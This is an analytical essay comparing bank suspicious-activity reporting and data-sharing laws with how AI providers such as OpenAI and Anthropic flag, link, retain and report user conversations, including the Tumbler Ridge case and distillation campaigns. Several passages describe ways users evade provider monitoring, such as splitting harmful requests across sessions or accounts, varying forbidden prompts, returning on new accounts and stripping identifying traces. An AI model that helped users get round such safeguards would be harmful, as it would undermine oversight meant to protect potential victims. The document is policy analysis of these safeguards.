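In Britain, sections 188 and 189 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 have allowed banks to share information about customers since January 2024. Section 188 covers direct exchanges between businesses subject to the money-laundering rules. One business may ask another about a customer if it has reason to believe the answer would help it carry out its checks or tackle economic crime, which includes fraud. A business may also send a warning without being asked if it has restricted a customer, dropped them or refused them a service because of concerns about economic crime. Section 189 lets banks and certain other firms share similar warnings through an intermediary, such as a shared database.

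A bank that meets the conditions does not breach its duty of confidence, and the customer cannot sue it for sharing the information. But unlike Singapore's law, the British act makes no exception to data protection law, so a bank must still have a lawful reason to use the data and must share no more than it needs to. Although the act doesn't require the bank to tell the customer, data protection law often does, except when telling the customer would make crime harder to prevent.

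The British request route is looser than its American counterpart because a bank checking a new customer can ask the customer's old bank for help without first suspecting a crime. The bank still has to ask about a particular customer, so it cannot use this route to search another bank's records for patterns.

### The Dutch banks that pooled their data

In 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to find unusual patterns that individual banks could not identify, according to Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility*. The banks sent TMNL their business customers' transactions, with codes in place of identifying details. TMNL's software searched the combined data and sent alerts to the banks, whose own analysts investigated them.

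Suppose three companies use different banks, and money passes from the first company to the second, then to the third, and back to the first. Each bank sees only its own customer receiving a payment and making another, so the circle is visible only in the combined data. None of the American, British or Singaporean schemes would reliably catch this, because no bank has a reason to start asking questions.

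Pooling customer data works only if the pool includes people who have done nothing suspicious, and European data protection authorities objected to including them. In October 2022, the Dutch authority warned that a government bill on joint monitoring, which would also have covered private customers, could allow mass surveillance by banks. In March 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, responded to proposed EU rules that would let banks and other private companies share customer data to combat money laundering. The board doubted that such sharing was necessary and proportionate, worried that people could lose access to banking because of it, and urged EU legislators to leave the provisions out.

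The legislators kept the idea but narrowed it. Article 75 of Regulation 2024/1624, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, allows "partnerships for information sharing" from July 10, 2027. Banks and other businesses under the regulation can join, and public authorities may take part within their powers. Members may exchange identity details, transactions, risk assessments and suspicions where this is strictly necessary for their customer checks and suspicion reports. The main safeguards are as follows:

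- Members may share data only about customers who present a higher risk, or about whom they need more information to determine whether the risk is higher.
- Before a partnership starts work, it must assess the effects on data protection, and supervisors must verify its safeguards.
- Members must record each exchange and use measures such as replacing names with codes.
- A bank may not refuse or drop a customer because of a partner's information without assessing that information itself.
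- Members may share the output of an algorithm only if humans have adequately overseen the process.

Article 75 gives banks a legal basis for sharing but no equivalent of the American safe harbour, so a bank that shares too much can still be liable under data protection law. A separate article forbids banks from telling customers about reports of suspicious activity.

The newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported in February 2024 that the Dutch banks' joint monitoring did not comply with the new regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. In July, without waiting for 2027, the banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began to wind the company down, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024)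 presented the banks' announcement more positively, as an adaptation to a law that would give cooperation between banks a broad legal basis.

Article 75 gives banks across the EU a way to share data, and Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) describes new possibilities under it after the failure of TMNL. But Article 75 limits sharing to higher-risk customers, while TMNL had to collect ordinary customers' payments because it could not know in advance which ones would form a circle. This is presumably the incompatibility the banks had in mind.

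The banks gave a legal reason for stopping, so the closure is not evidence that pooled monitoring fails to catch criminals. The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports, called the decision "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). It drew attention to the use of criminal cash to pay workers in businesses such as parcel delivery, construction and healthcare. The unit had a point about the timing, since the regulation would not apply for another three years, but the banks would have had to keep paying for a system they expected to become unlawful.

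### Suspicion before sharing

Unlike TMNL, every scheme now in force requires somebody to have a reason to ask about a particular customer or activity before a bank can share its data, and so does Article 75.

| Scheme | What has to come first | Whose data the banks share |
|---|---|---|
| US section 314(a) | Police certify credible evidence against a named suspect | Suspects with a match |
| US section 314(b) | A bank suspects possible money laundering, terrorism or, on FinCEN's reading, fraud | People and organisations relevant to the suspicion |
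| Singapore's COSMIC | A customer shows several red flags | Flagged customers |
| UK act of 2023 | A business asks about a customer, or acts against one | That customer |
| EU Article 75 | A customer presents a higher risk, or a bank needs to find out whether this is so | Those customers |
| TMNL (closed) | Nothing | Business customers in general |

The line is not perfectly sharp. A British bank can ask about a customer it does not yet suspect, and a European partnership could broadly interpret the clause on customers whose risk is still unclear. Singapore may also test the line again with an industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks, which MAS will begin studying early in 2027, according to Zaidi (2026), in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*. If that system takes in every customer's payments, it will resemble TMNL more than COSMIC.

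Requiring suspicion first keeps banks from sharing most customers' records, but it also means that the three deposits of $4,000 will probably go unnoticed unless the customer does something else to attract attention, such as asking a teller how to avoid the form. The same would be true of someone who got the parts of a phishing kit from three different chatbot companies. Under rules like those for banks, the companies could warn each other once one of them had caught this person, but they could not pool everyone's conversations to look for the kit.

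## Does bank reporting catch crime, and at what cost?

Bank reports often help investigators look into people they already suspect, and occasionally they prompt a new case. Nobody knows how much crime they catch overall, because law enforcement agencies rarely record what came of each report and nobody can count the laundering that banks miss. The costs are somewhat easier to measure, though official estimates cover only part of them.

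### How many reports there are

American banks, casinos, money transmitters and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN.

Butler's *More SARs, not better ones*, a Thomson Reuters Institute article, gives a lower but plausible figure of just over 4.1 million SARs for 2025. Butler also says, wrongly, that every count FinCEN has published leaves out continuing-activity reports, the follow-ups on customers a bank has already reported. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides the 2,751,694 SARs of 2019 into 2,335,559 original reports and 416,135 continuing ones.

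The confusion arises because FinCEN has two counts of SARs. For 2023, Thomson Reuters found 3.8 million in one and 4.6 million in the other. Jim Richards, a former Wells Fargo compliance chief, explained that the lower count covers only original reports. Butler estimates that continuing and corrected reports add about 20%, which would raise 4.1 million to 4.9 million, close to FinCEN's total for a slightly different twelve months.

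In 2019, ten filers sent nearly half of all suspicious activity reports, while 56% of filers sent fewer than ten each. The national total therefore depends heavily on how cautious a few companies choose to be.

### How often investigators use them

Most CTRs probably go unread. Institutions filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The 5.4% figure understates their use, because some federal agencies search the data through their own systems. In fiscal 2025, those systems handled 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches of bank reports.

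GAO still concluded that FinCEN does not need many of the CTRs it receives. If the $10,000 threshold had risen with inflation, it would have reached $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. Some agencies told GAO that large CTRs combining the cash of unrelated parties were not useful to them. An AI provider that wrongly linked strangers' accounts would likewise produce reports that combine the activity of unrelated people.

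Investigators use SARs more, but mostly on people they have already found. FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025 come from the FBI and from the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| IRS criminal cases in which agents searched bank reports | 94% |
| New IRS criminal cases whose main subject appears in a bank report | 88.6% |
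| New IRS criminal cases that began with a bank report | 11.7% |
| FBI drug and organised crime task force investigations linked to a SAR or CTR | 47.6% |
| FBI complex financial crime investigations linked to a SAR or CTR | 38.8% |
| FBI international terrorism investigations linked to a SAR or CTR | 15.1% |

The 11.7% is the share of IRS cases that began with a bank report of any kind, and SARs started 89.3% of those cases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, misreads it as the share that began with a SAR. Cato estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025. On that estimate, about 275 began with a SAR, or one for every 17,500 SARs filed that year. A SAR therefore has a very small chance of starting an IRS case. This is not the success rate of the whole system, because other agencies also open cases from SARs.

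The larger percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look. More than 20 million CTRs are filed each year, so many people who handle cash are in the database whether or not they have done anything wrong. A link to a report does not mean that the report helped. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank reports in fiscal 2025, but that figure does not show how many it would have arrested anyway. FinCEN also cites a 98% conviction rate for IRS cases with bank reports, but gives no rate for cases without them.

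About 1,400 users of FinCEN's search tool answered a survey, and 90% said the data had helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. Better evidence would require agencies to record which reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that they usually do not, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which of their reports were useful.

### The case for an archive

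Defenders of the system reply that a report shouldn't be judged by whether it starts a case. Guy Ficco, head of IRS criminal investigation, calls the filings "essential puzzle pieces", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. The café owner's SAR may go unread for three years until an investigator looking into one of his suppliers searches for his name. Agencies reviewed 16,172 bank reports, or about 440 per case, in the 37 successful prosecutions they nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards. These were presumably among the best cases, but they show that old reports can be valuable together even if none would have justified an investigation alone.

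Reporting may also deter crime. The café owner split up his cash because he feared a report, but he changed his method instead of stopping. None of the figures above measures how many people stop.

The archive argument is fairly convincing for bank records, but it also supports keeping reports on innocent people, since nobody knows in advance which reports will matter. Applied to chatbots, it would justify a government database of conversations that somebody once found suspicious, which is much more intrusive than a list of deposits.

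### How many alerts are false

The Bank Policy Institute collected estimates from 13 banks in 2018 and found that 42% of the alerts that analysts had turned into cases led to a SAR. FinCEN had no comparable data for casinos and other filers, so it applied the 42% to all filers in its 2020 notice. From that rate, it calculated that institutions reviewed about 5.6 million cases in 2019 and closed 3.2 million of them without a report.

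This does not mean that 42% of alerts are correct, because analysts have already thrown out the obvious mistakes. The figure one would want is precision, the share of alerts that point to a real crime. If everyone whose alert or case the bank closes is innocent, then

$$P(\text{crime}\mid\text{alert}) = P(\text{case}\mid\text{alert}) \times P(\text{SAR}\mid\text{case}) \times P(\text{crime}\mid\text{SAR}).$$

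Only the middle term has a published estimate here, 0.42. For the first term, FinCEN said in 2020 that it lacked detailed information about how banks sort alerts. The last term depends on outcomes that law enforcement agencies do not usually track. If, for illustration, half of alerts became cases and half of SARs concerned real crimes, about one alert in ten would point to a real crime (0.5 × 0.42 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1).

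### What it costs

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) estimates that suspicious activity reports (SARs) cost $326.8 million a year. It multiplies the 4,367,197 SARs filed in 2022 by 1.98 hours each and $37.79 an hour. FinCEN based the hours on assumptions it made in 2020, such as 20 minutes to review a case for an original report and 25 minutes to record why a case did not merit one. The estimate leaves out the cost of monitoring software, sorting alerts and gathering evidence for a case, so the true cost must be higher, perhaps much higher.

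GAO examined the total cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at 11 banks in 2018. That cost was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, identity checks made up 29% of the cost and reporting made up 28%.

The burden on very small firms can be even heavier. Australia is extending its rules to businesses such as law firms and estate agents, and a government analysis estimated that a business with a turnover below A$200,000 would face ongoing costs of A$6,020 a year, or at least 3% of its turnover. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator, expects ready-made compliance programmes to reduce the costs (*Cost to small business*, 2026).

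*Project Aurora Phase 2*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares worldwide compliance costs of $274 billion with seizures of $20 billion to $50 billion a year, about 1% of what criminals launder. The BIS is an organisation owned by central banks. The cost figure is an estimate by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products and so has an interest in a high number. The comparison also leaves out other benefits of reporting, such as convictions and deterrence.

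### Why banks report too much

A bank may be fined for missing a money launderer, but reporting an innocent customer takes only an hour or two of staff time. "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much," Richards told Butler. Banks therefore practice defensive reporting, filing reports to protect themselves even when they doubt that a crime has taken place. US Treasury officials have acknowledged that the perceived need to report every borderline case "flooded the system with noise", according to PYMNTS.

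Takáts (2011) built the first formal model of the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In the model, banks monitor transactions, and the government uses their reports to choose whom to investigate. It fines banks that fail to report money laundering. If the fine is too large, banks also report transactions they consider hardly suspicious. A bank that reports everybody gives the government no more information than one that reports nobody.

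A stripped-down version shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose a bank thinks there is a probability $p$ that a customer is laundering money. A report costs it $c$, and if the customer is guilty and the bank has stayed silent, it can expect to pay a fine of $F$. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

$$pF > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{F}.$$

FinCEN's estimates imply that $c$ is about $75. With an expected fine of $7,500, the bank should report anyone who has more than a 1% chance of being guilty. If the expected fine is $75,000, the cutoff falls to 0.1%.

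Suppose investigators have time to follow up 200 reports. If banks send 200 and half of them identify criminals, the investigators find 100 criminals. If banks instead send 10,000 reports that include 150 criminals, investigators who pick 200 at random will find about three, even though the banks have reported more criminals.

This result depends on investigators being unable to tell strong reports from weak ones. An investigator who already has a name can look up the reports on that person and ignore the millions of others. Over-reporting therefore makes reports much less useful as first leads but does less harm to their use as an archive, which may partly explain why so few IRS cases begin with a report.

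There is evidence that pressure on banks can also produce good reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used detailed data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare how reporting changed at inspected banks and at others. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding lends some support to Wheeler's view that the state should test a company's monitoring programme as a whole. It doesn't refute Takáts, because an inspection is not the same as a fine for one missed criminal.

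### Machine-written reports

AI makes reports cheaper to write, and lowering $c$ in the inequality above has the same effect as raising the fine. If software cut the cost of a report from $75 to $7.50, a bank facing an expected fine of $7,500 would have reason to report anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being guilty. Richards expects AI agents to produce more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer".

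In December 2025, Katie Miller, deputy chief executive of Australia's financial regulator AUSTRAC, warned against a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports with plenty of data but little intelligence value, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. Miller said banks might be sending large volumes of reports simply to avoid penalties. AUSTRAC officials had met several banks, and industry sources said one major bank was privately reprimanded. The agency's workload was already large, with 381,758 suspicious matter reports, the Australian equivalent of SARs, counted in its *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024).

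Yet AUSTRAC has also rebuked wealth managers because 98% of them filed no such report in 2025. Both complaints may be fair, but a cautious compliance officer who hears them will probably keep filing. AI companies that had to report users could very easily automate the filing.

### Customers who did nothing wrong

A bank may close the account of a customer it wrongly suspects. iTnews' *Australia's Big 4 banks 'exit' thousands of suspected mule accounts* reports that the country's four biggest banks flagged or closed thousands of accounts in one financial year, using AI and other scam-detection tools. A mule account is one that criminals use to move stolen money. The banks described their numbers inconsistently. Such counts also mix fraudsters with people who unknowingly lent their account to one and people who did nothing wrong, so they can't show how often banks make mistakes.

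Regulators can lead banks to close accounts without ordering them to. AUSTRAC wrote to banks asking them to look harder at tobacco retailers, whose cash deposits and card payments can hide the profits of illegal tobacco. AUSTRAC says many banks tightened their controls, and some dropped high-risk customers where they could not manage the risk. It counts this as a success against organised crime. But a shop that sells legal cigarettes for cash can look a lot like one that sells illegal ones, and a bank that earns little from a small shop has little incentive to find out which it is. The customers wrongly dropped are therefore likely to be those whose ordinary business involves a lot of cash, though the number of closures alone cannot show this.

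Such customers may never learn the reason. In Australia it is a crime for a bank to disclose that it has made a suspicious matter report, a rule that National Australia Bank has criticised as "outdated", according to iTnews' *NAB finds legal limits for GenAI in fight against financial crime*. American banks must keep their reports secret too.

Losing a chatbot account is usually less serious than losing a bank account, because the user can open one with another company the same day, while someone without a bank account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent. But if chatbot companies shared their bans, one mistaken ban could shut a person out of all of them.

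### What pooling data might add

None of these figures shows whether banks would catch more criminals if they combined their data. Project Aurora, run by the BIS Innovation Hub, tested this on a computer-generated payment network with more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted money-laundering patterns in the network and trained algorithms to find them using data from a single institution, a whole country, or several countries together. They also compared central pooling with decentralised and hybrid arrangements, and used privacy technologies that allow analysis of encrypted data, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*.

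According to BIS, the pooled approach detected up to three times as much money laundering in complex schemes as the current approach and reduced false positives by up to 80%. Both figures are best cases. Aurora's pooled approach also used machine learning, while the current approach applies fixed rules to each bank's own data, so some of the improvement may come from better software that a bank could use alone. BIS does conclude that collaborative analysis works better than analysis by isolated institutions, as one would expect when money moves in a circle through three banks.

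The advantage of the artificial data was that the researchers knew which accounts were used to launder money, so they could measure a detector's false alarms and also its recall, the share of laundering it catches. Banks cannot measure recall, because they never learn about most of the laundering they miss. But the algorithms only had to find patterns that the researchers had thought to plant, and nobody in the simulation changed tactics after an account was closed. The BIS says that real-world trials are needed and lists legal, technical and data protection obstacles to them.

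## What do AI providers already link, keep and report?

Unlike American banks, which must report suspicious customers, AI providers have no general duty to report suspicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic still scan conversations, link some of them, close accounts and occasionally contact the police, mostly under rules that they write and can change.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes an initial screening by software, which includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known illegal ones. When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case on for closer investigation,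 or find that the user broke the rules. OpenAI may then disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

This is much like the way a bank passes an alert to an analyst and then to a senior officer. But a banned user knows about the ban and can appeal, whereas the café owner never saw the report and so could not contest it.

The reviewer links sessions by looking at past behaviour, but only after the software has flagged something. Someone who collects the parts of a phishing kit through five unremarkable requests may never come to a reviewer's attention.

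OpenAI also links conversations without involving a person. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records warning signs from earlier conversations. Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday asks in a new chat when the office car park empties. Monday's note lets ChatGPT treat Thursday's question more cautiously. OpenAI uses the notes only for suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, and says it may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It has therefore started with some of the most private things people type, although the argument for combining requests is stronger for malware, where the pieces a user requests matter more than the user's state of mind.

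In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for a month if they wanted to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". An attacker might, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Other examples are espionage and data extortion campaigns, which Anthropic's classifiers can recognise only from many requests taken together. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, the software flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

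### How long the records last

A provider can link only data it has kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for Claude's consumer plans. Its *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, gives the periods for its most capable models. OpenAI's periods come from *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026).

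| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude consumer chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude consumer chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Claude consumer chat that software flags as a violation | Up to 2 years for the chat, up to 7 years for its safety scores |
| Business use of Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days by default, longer for a safety investigation or legal duty |
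| Business use of OpenAI's models under zero data retention | Not kept after processing, except images flagged as possible child abuse |
| OpenAI user data that US authorities ask it to preserve | 90 days, plus 90 more on request |

In its account of how it enforces its rules, OpenAI does not say how long it keeps flagged ChatGPT conversations. It says only that it keeps safety summaries for "a limited time".

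The 30-day deletion period matters for the kind of attack that Isak and Dressman tested because the harmless-looking steps might not trigger any flags. A Claude user who deleted each chat could then expect Anthropic to erase it within a month. Anthropic may keep chats longer if necessary to combat violations, but it would first have to suspect one.

For flagged users, Anthropic may keep a safety score for five years after deleting the chat that produced it. Once the chat is gone, nobody can check whether the score was right. A bank, by contrast, has to keep the evidence behind a suspicious activity report for as long as the report itself.

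### The two failures before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 at her former school before taking her own life, according to British Columbia's court filing, described in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police had announced her name, paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*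 (2026) reported. It then gave that account to the police.

OpenAI responded in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will call the police. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary promised to keep refining the criteria with Canadian officials, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically review how sensitive the automated systems are. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

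OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to detect Van Rootselaar when she returned with a second account. The company found that account once it had her name, much as banks search by name when they answer a section 314(a) inquiry. A bank would probably have recognised her as soon as she applied for another account, because it would have asked for an identification number.

**The reporting threshold** failed earlier, when reviewers judged the first account by a standard that OpenAI no longer thinks is right. Linkage played no part in this failure, because the reviewers were already looking at that account.

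The case therefore supports linking less strongly than it first appears to. If OpenAI had recognised Van Rootselaar when she returned and applied its June 2025 standard, it might only have banned her again. A referral in June 2025 would have reached the police about eight months before the attack, though nobody can know what they would have done with it. It is also easier to judge that an account deserved a referral after a massacre than before one. Harmless people could meet the looser criteria too, and O'Leary's letter gives no figure for how many would.

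British Columbia sued OpenAI in a California federal court in September 2026, after separate suits by victims' families and survivors. Citing whistleblowers and Wall Street Journal reporting, the province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act. It also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the account without permanently blocking the user. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. If the province is right about the staff, the problem was less the written threshold than who made the final decision.

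On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. Days earlier, a judge had ordered the release of the chat logs (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI argues that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

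OpenAI cites these numbers in ChatGPT's defence, but they also suggest how much information could have been combined across sessions. Keeping a running count of a user's refused requests is about the simplest way to do this. If most of the refusals occurred in one account, the count wouldn't require linking accounts. But refusals can be mistaken, and a high count might also flag a novelist writing about violence.

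### What reaches the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Anthropic's wording is broader, since it includes property and does not require the harm to be imminent, but it permits disclosure without committing Anthropic to it. Both standards are much stricter than the one for suspicious activity reports.

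Constantin describes a Florida case in which a woman allegedly told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law on written threats of mass shootings. She said she used AI like a diary.

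Most of Anthropic's other known referrals concern threats against Anthropic itself. It has reported at least nine such threats to the San Francisco police this year, five of them from conversations with Claude or its customer support service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records that the San Francisco Standard obtained. In all five cases the company handed over identifying details such as names, email addresses and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat:

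- In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote to customer support that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a violent criminal history and judged the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man says Anthropic was right to report him. He still uses Claude.
- On July 29 a user told Claude that he or she would bring explosives to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported this the next day, when no attack had happened, and its analyst told the police he did not find the threat credible.
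- In August a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive in his sights. The man later said he had been joking. The employee who spoke to the police was not worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident.

Anthropic, like a bank that files reports defensively, has more to lose by staying silent about a real threat than by reporting an empty one. But a company might be quicker to report a doubtful threat against its own staff than one against a stranger, so these cases are a poor guide to Anthropic's general practice.

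Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that outsiders cannot find out who at Anthropic decides whether to report a user, how fast they decide, or what threshold they use. Anthropic reported the July threat within a day, but the August user wrote on a Friday afternoon and the police did not hear until the following Tuesday morning.

All these users made explicit threats that a reader could recognise from one or two messages. None of the referrals was based on a combination of innocent-looking requests, so we can learn little from them about how police would handle a report of that kind. The Florida case is the closest example, because the message about the gun made the earlier threat more alarming.

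Local police can do little about some serious misuse, but the AI provider can cut off the user. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, reports that Anthropic disrupted work by a foreign military laboratory on a mosquito-borne virus.

OpenAI's rules are stricter when the police approach the company first. American police need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain a user's conversations, and at least a subpoena for other account data. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or a warning would be dangerous or counterproductive. Once his bank has reported him, the café owner is protected by neither a warrant or subpoena requirement nor advance notice. A bank-style duty would therefore change what the police can obtain, as well as how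 often providers report to them.

### Finding one operator behind thousands of accounts

The largest published example of linkage between accounts concerns distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use.

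The prompts looked harmless too. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. What gave the campaigns away was that variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic then used other traces to work out who was behind them:

- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.
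- Metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed some of the links. Anthropic competes with the three firms it accuses and published its conclusions without the underlying logs, but several independent kinds of evidence supported those conclusions.

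Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, who offer access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not sell it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests. Even if Anthropic correctly concluded that one operator controlled those accounts, it could be wrong to treat all their requests as coming from one user.

Accounts used for distillation are also comparatively easy to link, because distillation is only worthwhile with a huge volume of requests. A person who opens three accounts to collect three parts of a phishing kit leaves a provider much less to match. Anthropic linked thousands of accounts in these campaigns. OpenAI missed a second account belonging to someone it had banned for violence.

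Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its own models, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026). Khilar writes that providers first try to link the accounts behind such campaigns through network, payment and device data, but that a determined attacker can remove those traces.

### Identity checks and warnings between companies

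A verified identity would make it much easier to link a user's requests, and providers have started to ask for one in some cases. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It offers its Mythos models only to approved partners. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a machine-written summary, the company's privacy policy covers images of government identity documents and faces. These checks are still far less than banks must ask of every customer.

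Most of what AI companies tell one another is about attacks. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Neither company describes anything like the shared watchlist in Singapore's COSMIC.

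### What providers cannot see

Many people use a model through another company's product. When a shop builds a customer service bot on Claude, all the shoppers' questions may reach Anthropic under the shop's account. Linking the sessions in that account would combine the questions of thousands of strangers, so even the first level of linkage would fail to isolate one person's requests.

The shop can help by attaching a hashed identifier to each request. A hash is a code that a program computes from data such as an email address. The program always produces the same code from the same address, so the provider can tell that two requests came from one shopper without learning who the shopper is. But another shop may compute its codes differently, so the provider could not match a shopper across the two. A dishonest business can also invent as many codes as it likes.

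Anthropic has seen attackers use business customers' stolen credentials and says this misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

Zero data retention also makes patterns across requests harder to detect, because the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and answers. OpenAI's existing checks on such traffic can judge only one interaction at a time. Anthropic's 30-day rule was meant to prevent this problem, but hospitals, banks and law firms found it hard to accept, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across stored interactions that only the customer can read. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.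 Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' approaches as competing.

By early September Anthropic had announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. As of November, 30-day retention was still the default for Anthropic's most capable models, so Willing's headline that Anthropic was dropping its retention requirement overstates the change. Until the new system was ready, eligible businesses could use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, but this exception did not cover Mythos.

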